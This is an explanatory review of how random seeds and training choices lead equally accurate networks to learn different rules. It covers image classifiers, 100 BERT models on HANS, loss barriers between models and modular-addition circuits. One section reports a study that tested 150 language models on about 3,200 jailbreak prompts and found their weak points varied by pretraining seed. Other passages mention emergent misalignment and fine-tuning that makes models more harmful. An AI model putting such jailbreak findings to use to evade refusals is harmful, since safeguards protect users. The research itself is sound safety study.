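Suppose the cows in a set of training photographs nearly always stand on grass. If grass predicts the label "cow" better than the animal's shape does, any pipeline that rewards accuracy will favor networks that rely on grass. The networks from every training run will then fail on a cow at the beach. The study calls this a structural failure, because the goal of high accuracy on photographs like the training ones conflicts with the behavior the developer wants. If shape and grass predict the label equally well, there is no conflict, but some networks may rely on shape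 and others on grass, so their scores on cows at the beach will vary widely.

Both problems can appear in a single test. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between networks. All the runs shared most of this loss, and a network two standard deviations above the average would still have scored only about 25%. Choosing the best seed would have recovered little of the lost accuracy, even though the spread was many times larger than on clean images.

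### What the outputs leave open

The study describes the models as encoding distinct solutions, but it infers this from their behavior without examining their internals. Different outputs prove that two networks compute different functions, but don't show which features each network uses or whether the difference is large. Two classifiers could rely on the same features and weight them slightly differently. If many pixelated images lie close to the boundary between two classes, this small difference could change many answers. The polygenic scores are the exception, because anyone can see which variants each model uses.

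Networks with similar stress-test scores can also behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet pairs of networks disagreed on about 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on the ordinary test. With accuracy so low, two networks can give different wrong answers for the same image.

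### Later evidence

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, examined how meaningful small differences on ordinary tests are. He trained an image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so nearly all of the variation was luck with particular test images. Jordan did find real differences between runs when the test data came from a different distribution, as the 2020 study had reported.

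This result complicates a warning about medical imaging from Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. They collected published standard deviations between seeds, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on accuracy-like scales. They then simulated comparisons between two methods, using a standard deviation of 0.01, and concluded that a 1% advantage would often be spurious, however large the test set. But the published values came from tests with fewer than 200 cases, so they probably include much of the luck that Jordan measured, which shrinks as the test set grows. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets, but they expect variation within subgroups to remain.

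The clearest recent confirmation comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech model from six random seeds on 460 hours of clean English speech from LibriSpeech. Word error rates varied between seeds by 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, another speech collection. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score did worst on Common Voice. For Black speakers, the worst-served group in a third data set, error rates varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual confidence interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide because it includes variation from the choice of test recordings but not from retraining.

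All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout. With dropout off, the main fairness measure kept 78% of its standard deviation. Ginjala and colleagues suspect data order is responsible, but they did not control for rounding differences in the hardware. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered more than the degree of audio compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. The amount of speech alone does not explain this drop, since the seed's effect had grown between 100 and 460 hours of clean speech.

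Text models trained from scratch look more stable, at least in their average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs with sudden spikes in training loss. The models were less consistent in their individual answers, with agreement between seeds settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on gender-bias benchmarks varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly designed benchmarks rather than to real differences in bias. The same doubt applies to the BERT results, though unreliable measurement alone would not make models from the same pretraining run resemble each other.

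*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three seeds of a larger model, with three billion parameters, differed by 0.5 points in average score across a range of tasks and by 1.6 on a grammar test. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also used three seeds, but only for fine-tuning, and found that measures of cognitive bias varied somewhat more than scores on a general knowledge test. Both results fit the 2020 pattern, but the gaps are modest, three seeds give a poor estimate of spread, and these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

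### Stress tests and constraints

D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers write down what an application requires beyond ordinary accuracy and design stress tests for those requirements. A stress test for a retinal classifier could use images from a type of camera left out of training. Developers can then add constraints that favor models that behave as required. D'Amour and Heller say these constraints could come from pretraining, knowledge of cause and effect, or data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. They expect the tests to need repeated revision as requirements and conditions change.

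Ordinary validation cannot replace these tests. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* describes a method that trains several models together and forces them to rely on different features, most of which standard training misses. The paper concludes that developers cannot use scores on familiar data to identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without making further assumptions.

A constraint can work well when the developer knows exactly what should not matter. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compared an ordinary network with one designed to handle rotated inputs consistently. Each had to turn an object to a target orientation. Across five seeds, the ordinary network's error was 4.5 to 15.2 degrees larger on unfamiliar orientations than on familiar ones, while the constrained network's error never grew by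 more than 0.3 degrees. The paper is a preprint and covers only one task, whose symmetry was known in advance.

No such exact rule exists for most photographs. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) tested image models on data with several misleading cues, including backgrounds and watermarks, and found that methods designed to remove reliance on one cue could increase reliance on another. A developer who adds a constraint therefore needs to repeat the other stress tests on several seeds.

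Even studies that measure seed variation do not always measure it on outside data. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), which also classifies retinal photographs, used three seeds on its internal test of 656 images and found standard deviations in accuracy of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. It used only one seed for all its tests on outside data, where the 2020 results suggest the spread would be wider.

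## One hundred BERT models with the same score and different rules

A drop in accuracy on pixelated photographs shows that two networks differ but reveals little about what each one is doing. Stress tests can be more precise with language, because researchers can write sentences on which two specific rules give opposite answers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used such sentences to compare 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*.

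The models were trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of labeled sentence pairs. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT weights, with a small classifier added on top. The runs differed only in the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

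All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the 9,815 held-out pairs in MNLI's development set. McCoy and colleagues used this set because the labels of the official test set are not public. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Two models that are each wrong 16% of the time could disagree on up to 32% of the pairs, so the runs were much more alike on ordinary sentences than similar accuracy alone would guarantee.

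### Sentences that separate two rules

The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that targets shortcuts a model could learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Consider this pair:

- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

The word-overlap rule incorrectly gives the label "entailment". A syntactic rule compares who visited whom in each sentence and gives "non-entailment" because the roles have switched. But both rules give "entailment" when the first sentence is "The tourists by the actor called the authors" and the second is "The tourists called the authors". Training on pairs like this one therefore doesn't favor either rule.

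Accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped. The table shows the results for all five kinds of pair in which the words overlap but the correct answer is "non-entailment".

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
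| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50%. The best run did only modestly better than chance on swapped sentences, and no run came close to applying the syntactic rule consistently. Most runs relied heavily on word overlap but differed in how often they departed from it.

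Some of the spread may come from differences in how readily the runs predict "entailment" rather than in how well they handle syntax. A run that predicts "entailment" less readily will score higher on all the pairs in the table and lower on pairs where "entailment" is correct. Across the 100 runs, higher accuracy on the first kind of pair did tend to go with lower accuracy on the second, but the HANS scores alone cannot show how much of the spread comes from this.

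Earlier studies had found similar variation in networks trained on artificial data. McCoy and colleagues cite one in which 50 networks all scored above 99% on an ordinary test but ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on a harder one. Their own experiment showed that this variation also occurs with natural sentences not chosen to be ambiguous. They suggest that the loss has many equally good minima, so small random choices determine where a run ends up. They also expected more variation if BERT were pretrained again for each run, and the BERT results in the 2020 study later supported this.

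### Straight lines between the models

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for these separate minima in the same 100 models. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the straight line between two models' weights, and called the largest barrier on any stretch of that line the convexity gap.

Two models that both did well on the word-overlap pairs, or both did badly, could generally be joined by a line without a substantial loss barrier. Lines between a model that did well and one that did badly tended to cross a region of higher loss. Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by convexity gap alone, which split them into groups of 88 and 12. The larger group averaged 30.1% on the word-overlap pairs and the smaller group averaged 9.6%, with every model in the smaller group scoring below about 16%.

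The larger group used a different shortcut. Its models tended to predict that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it, for example that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". A network has to recognize clauses to make this mistake, so Juneja and colleagues call the larger group syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware, although neither follows the correct rule.

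Unlike the HANS scores, the barriers suggest that the groups differ in more than their tendency to answer "entailment". If two models had the same internal features and differed only in that tendency, a model halfway between them would have an intermediate tendency, and there would be no barrier. Neuron order does not explain the barriers either. All the runs began from the same pretrained weights, and when Juneja and colleagues searched for a better matching of the neurons, the best one they found left every neuron where it was.

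The groups also came entirely from the loss on ordinary sentences, so a developer could in principle use the same measurement to detect that some runs had learned a different rule without first guessing what the rule was. More training would not necessarily move the runs into one group. When Juneja and colleagues trained models to recognize duplicate questions, models near the boundary between two groups sometimes drifted toward the larger one, but those deep inside either group moved further in.

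However, the groups match the rules only loosely. Accuracy on the word-overlap pairs varied widely even within the larger group, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Based on the reported means and standard deviations, group membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in accuracy among the 100 models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the match when it describes dividing the models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to dividing them by connectivity.

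The groups also differed slightly on ordinary sentences, scoring 84.4% and 83.9%, a gap 2.5 times the standard deviation within a group. For the duplicate-question models, ordinary scores separated the groups more clearly than the stress test did, so those groups may reflect general quality as much as which rule the models learned.

The pattern also depends on how the model is trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on the word-overlap pairs and showed no clear groups. The groups also largely disappeared in BERT when the classifier was trained alone before the rest of the network. Loss barriers separate the original groups only along straight lines, and curved paths of nearly constant loss connect them. The barriers indicate that the networks compute differently, but they can't be used to tell which neurons or attention heads are responsible.

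### When the seed decides the rule

McCoy and colleagues could not determine why this task allowed models to learn different rules, because they did not control what was in MNLI. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used artificial English in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, so they could vary the training data and run 50 seeds on each version.

Their small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the correct question, and so does moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

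- **First auxiliary:** Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?
- **Main-clause auxiliary:** Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?

Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The training data could also include statements that the network only had to copy, and these determined which rule it learned. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn example, the networks from all 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all the copied statements had one, the networks strongly favored that rule. All the networks scored 100% on the ordinary test.

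The seed mattered most when parts of the training data favored different rules. When about 10% of the mixture was simpler statements, some runs settled on one rule and some on the other, so their accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules was close to either 0% or 100%. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy on these sentences rose and fell throughout training while their ordinary score stayed perfect. For these unstable runs, the rule a researcher finds depends on when training stops as well as on the seed. The two groups are clear only after the unstable runs are excluded.

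Qin and colleagues found a similar effect from the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five, the networks memorized those structures and did not apply either rule generally. Between about five and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned one of the rules. A result from one seed is therefore more trustworthy for some training sets than for others.

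*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in transformers trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the scores from different seeds formed a high cluster and a low one, so an average over seeds would describe few of the models. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each model fell in.

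### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied how networks carry out their rules, which none of these experiments did. They used 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. For each of 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), they trained 15 models, pairing each of five sets of starting weights with each of three data orders.

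Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(", where the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings where the rules disagree, most models fell into a counting group or a nesting group.

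A third, smaller group judged the separating strings by their first symbol alone. They could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, where it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on. If so, a network can contain a mechanism that has no visible effect on any ordinary test.

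Li and colleagues predicted a model's rule from how its attention heads behaved at the end of ordinary strings. In some heads, the attention on each symbol distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the separating strings. The attention patterns improved the prediction even when the depth and other settings were known, so they captured some of the variation between seeds.

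Although these heads predicted the nesting rule, ablation showed that some types worked against it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that formed questions like those in Qin and colleagues' study, removing the predictive heads did not change which rule the models followed. An attention pattern can therefore reliably predict a rule across many runs without being part of the mechanism behind it.

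Later summaries have blurred this distinction. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how training produces a model's behavior, and they cite the parentheses study as confirming a link between a mechanism and a behavior. They also say that groups of seeds correspond to different loss basins and different internal mechanisms. The BERT and parentheses studies each support part of this claim, but neither shows seed groups, loss basins and mechanisms corresponding in the same models. The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Naomi Saphra co-authored *Position* and the studies by Juneja, Qin and Li.

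### Large language models fine-tuned from several seeds

BERT and the small transformers are now mainly of historical interest, and there is little comparable evidence for large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The closest counterpart to the BERT experiment would compare how fine-tuned models with equal benchmark scores behave on safety tests. Recent studies have come close to this comparison but have not made it exactly.

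Fine-tuning the same model repeatedly does not always produce equal scores. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. After removing chance variation from the particular test examples, he estimated that the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on a range of language tasks. No seed was best on every task, and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, the reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

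Safety scores can also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different seeds and measured how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, the scores of a Llama model with one billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so a single run would have shown that harmfulness increased, but would not have reliably shown by how much.

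Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that it has been trained to refuse. They started from 75 pretrained models with one billion parameters each, using three seeds for each of 25 pretraining data sets. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

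The table shows how closely these failure rates matched between two models, after a correction for the randomness of sampled answers.

| What differs between the two models | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data as well | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed altered the pattern of weaknesses far more than changing the order of the safety training, and using different pretraining data as well made little further difference. These results held for all 25 data sets and for smaller models. Human labels on a sample of the answers gave the same results, so an error by the automated judge is unlikely to explain them.

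The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. Two models can therefore have similar overall failure rates but different weak points, like the image classifiers that scored nearly the same on ObjectNet but disagreed on half of the pictures.

Reusing the same seed did not reproduce the pattern. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the new models were barely more similar to the original and to each other than models from different seeds were. The runs had the same starting weights and data order, so they could differ only because of rounding on the processors and, in comparisons with the original, different hardware and software.

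A developer who tests one model learns only part of what to expect from another run of the same recipe. The type of jailbreak that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from a new pretraining seed in 27% of comparisons, compared with 67% for a model from a new safety-training seed. However, the most effective tenth of the prompts for one model still succeeded, on average, about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining seed.

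The safety-training seed had a small effect, but the 100 BERT models varied widely even though they also shared their pretrained weights. These results are not directly comparable, because a correlation over thousands of prompts can be high even if results differ greatly on a few kinds of prompt. The BERT runs also started with different random classifiers, whereas the safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples. The jailbreak study did not select models with equal benchmark scores, and it measured behavior without examining mechanisms.

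Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning does not easily produce very different models. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that learned one such task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could use the models' activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterward. This fits the jailbreak results, in which much of a model's behavior depended on the pretraining run it came from. But the search covered different schedules on a single task, so a search over many seeds could still find exceptions.

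## Modular addition: two algorithms, or one described twice

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers use the task because small networks learn to do it perfectly and are simple enough to analyze fully. Most of the experiments below use the modulus 59, which allows only 59² = 3,481 inputs, so a researcher can check all of them. Unusual inputs revealed differences among the BERT models and among the parentheses models. Modular addition has no such inputs, so two perfect networks can differ only in how strongly they favor the right answer and how they compute it.

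Networks trained on modular addition often memorize the training examples first and answer new ones correctly only much later, which is called grokking. To study this delay, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer and described the procedure that later authors call the Clock.

### The Clock

A network starts by turning each number into a list of learned values, its embedding. After training, the embeddings often contain circles, on which the number a sits at the point

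E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/n

Here n is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are neighbors on the circle, and at frequency 5 they are five places apart.

The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the point for a + b:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

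It then scores every possible answer c by how closely its direction matches this point:

score(c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c))

With modulus 12 and frequency 1, each unit corresponds to 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, and its neighbors 1 and 3 each score cos 30° ≈ 0.87.

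A single frequency is enough in principle, but when the modulus is large, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best one. With modulus 59, the gap is only 0.006. If a network adds the scores from frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the gap grows to 1.06 out of a maximum score of 3, because a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

The Clock must multiply one embedding by the other. Attention can do this because a head's attention weights depend on the input and multiply the information the head copies.

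### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers whose attention weights were constant, so attention could not multiply. These networks still reached 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues proposed that they average the two points instead:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or opposite that if the first cosine is negative. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, while that of 2 and 0, which also add up to 2, is at 30°, on the opposite side of the center. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the center, and the network has to determine which line that is. The name comes from the pizza-like slices around these lines.

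Absolute values remove the difference between opposite points, and a ReLU layer can compute them because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They also roughly double the midpoint's angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2t. The result is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a trained network gets a smoother result than this rough formula. Its neurons respond to waves of the same frequency that peak at different positions. Adding up their outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, and the exact area is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). In a network with 512 neurons, the error was 3–5% at each of its four frequencies.

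The table shows the Pizza's scores at frequency 1 for four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12. The Clock's scores would be 1 and 0.87 in every row.

| Inputs | Difference | Extra factor | Score of 2 | Score of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 9 and 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10 and 4 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center of the circle, so every answer scores 0. A second frequency can help because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually not opposite on another. At frequency 2, 10 and 4 fall on the same point and the factor is 1, but positions repeat every six numbers, so 2 and 8 get the same score. They also tie at every other even frequency, and the factor is 0 at every odd one, so no combination of Pizza scores can solve 10 + 4 modulo 12.

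An odd modulus such as 59 avoids this exact failure, because no two numbers are exactly opposite. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used mainly frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For numbers 26 apart, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

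These networks also contain another repair, which would work even for 10 + 4 modulo 12. Alongside a circle of frequency k, they have one of frequency 2k, whose midpoint they use without taking absolute values. It contributes

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

where w still belongs to frequency k. For 10 and 4, the first part equals 1, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Zhong and colleagues thought that these extra circles hardly affected the final predictions. Yip and colleagues found a larger effect in their own constant-attention network. The Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance in its scores, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. But when they looked only at the part of the output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% and the Clock formula for 85%. A network can therefore compute its answer in the Pizza's way and end up with scores that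 look like the Clock's.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort trained networks automatically.

- **Gradient symmetricity** is the average similarity between the effects of small changes in the two embeddings on an answer's score. In the Pizza the effects are the same, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. In the Clock they differ, because each embedding multiplies the other.
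- **Distance irrelevance** compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b with how much it varies among all pairs. It is low if the difference explains most of the variation, as in the Pizza.

A network with constant attention had values of 0.99 and 0.17 on these measures, and an ordinary transformer had 0.33 and 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is consistent with Yip and colleagues' result, because keeping only one circle removes the extra circle that makes the total look like a Clock's.

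Neither measure detects multiplication directly. Constant attention adds the two embeddings before the ReLU layer, which nearly guarantees symmetric effects whatever the network does next. Distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect the size of the variation. If the correct answer's score ranged only from 9.9 to 10.1, but all of that variation depended on a − b, the network would count as a Pizza even though its scores would almost exactly match those expected from the Clock.

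Zhong and colleagues varied the share of learned attention from 0 to 1, with constant attention making up the rest, to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. One-layer networks of width 128 shifted from the Pizza to the Clock as the share rose. Wider networks shifted at a higher share. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the ReLU layer more than attention, because each attention weight is a single number no matter how wide the network is.

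This is weaker evidence about the effects of random seeds than about those of design choices. Developers do not normally adjust the strength of attention, and a network with constant attention has a different architecture from an ordinary transformer. Developers more often adjust width, and a modest change in width could move a network near the boundary from one group to the other.

The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Among transformers with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings. The test requires the four main directions of variation in the embeddings to be almost pure waves of a single frequency, so a network that mixed several circles in these directions would fail. Some of the excluded networks may therefore use circles too. Others had embeddings that resembled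 a line, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### Permutations and other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set and that can always be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks learn the same procedure for every group.

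Chughtai and colleagues proposed a generalization of the Clock. Mathematicians can represent the members of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. In their account, the network stores matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for a combined with b and then with the inverse of c. This sum is largest when c is correct. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

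Each group has a limited set of basic representations, which in modular addition correspond to the frequencies, and a network can use any combination of them. One network trained on rearrangements of five objects relied on two of the six nontrivial representations, learning one early in training and the other much later. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general procedure in all the networks they compared, but the representations, their number and the order in which they appeared varied with the seed. They concluded that the evidence supports weak but not strong universality.

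Stander and colleagues soon challenged the claim that the procedure itself is shared. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they analyzed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions. They found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication, according to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

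A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 4 form a coset. If b is one of them, and a moves whatever is in place 4 to place 3, then doing b and then a moves object 1 to place 3. A network can combine several such facts to narrow the possibilities to one rearrangement.

Matrices and cosets can be two descriptions of the same stored information. A rearrangement can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row 4, column 1 if it moves object 1 to place 4, and a 0 otherwise, with the other cells filled in the same way. Each cell then records whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset, and multiplying two such matrices combines these facts exactly as in the example. One of the two representations in Chughtai and colleagues' network is this matrix with a constant part removed. This connection does not settle which description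 better predicts what individual neurons do. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) have since worked toward a unified account of these networks, and McCracken and colleagues tried to extend the coset account to modular addition.

### One procedure for all the networks

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one procedure, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after division by those numbers determine the remainder for the whole modulus. To compute 8 + 6 modulo 12, for example, we can use the factors 3 and 4. The sum, 14, leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, so the answer must be in the coset {2, 5, 8, 11}. It also leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 4, so the answer must be in the coset {2, 6, 10}. The answer is 2, the only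 number in both cosets.

Waves can carry this information. With modulus 12, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 3. The modulus 59 is prime, so no wave repeats early and there are no useful exact cosets. But some numbers are close together on a given circle. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it 17 × 7 = 119 places around the circle, which is two full turns plus one place, so 52, 0, 7 and 14 are consecutive points. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency gives higher scores to an approximate coset around the correct answer, and the network outputs the number that scores high at all its frequencies.

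They tested this account on networks with and without attention, with one to four layers and many different moduli. In the first layer, most neurons' values before the ReLU closely matched the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons' values with fitted waves left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings, although deeper layers in transformers also needed a wave in a + b.

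McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough. For the correct answer to lead by at least 10% of the maximum score with 90% probability, their formula gives 5 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and 9 for a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus. With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that produce them.

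These results support a substantial common pattern, but the procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem less closely than the name suggests. In the theorem, each remainder leaves several answers possible. With a prime modulus, every frequency already distinguishes all 59 answers, and additional frequencies only increase the correct answer's lead over the others. The procedure therefore resembles taking several noisy measurements more than splitting a problem into smaller ones.

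The definition of an approximate coset is also broad. Every wave is positive on a connected stretch of its circle, so any neuron that follows a single wave meets the definition, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The informative findings are that the neurons follow waves and that a network uses few of them. Neither finding rules out that the Clock and the Pizza combine the inputs in different ways. McCracken and colleagues compare the shared procedure to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

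### The same shape in the first layer

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise naturally. They grouped each network's neurons by frequency and studied the shape that all 3,481 inputs form in a group's activity just before the ReLU.

The shape depends on where each neuron's two waves peak:

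neuron(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and the inputs fill a disc. If they differ, the activity depends on both points separately, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Under the Clock, attention would pass only the angle of a + b to the ReLU layer, so the inputs would form a single circle.

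| Network | How the embeddings reach the ReLU layer | Usual shape |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, embeddings added | as a plain sum | disc |
| Transformer, constant attention (Pizza) | as a sum with fixed weights | disc |
| Transformer, learned attention (Clock) | as a sum with learned weights | disc |
| No attention, embeddings side by side | separately | torus |

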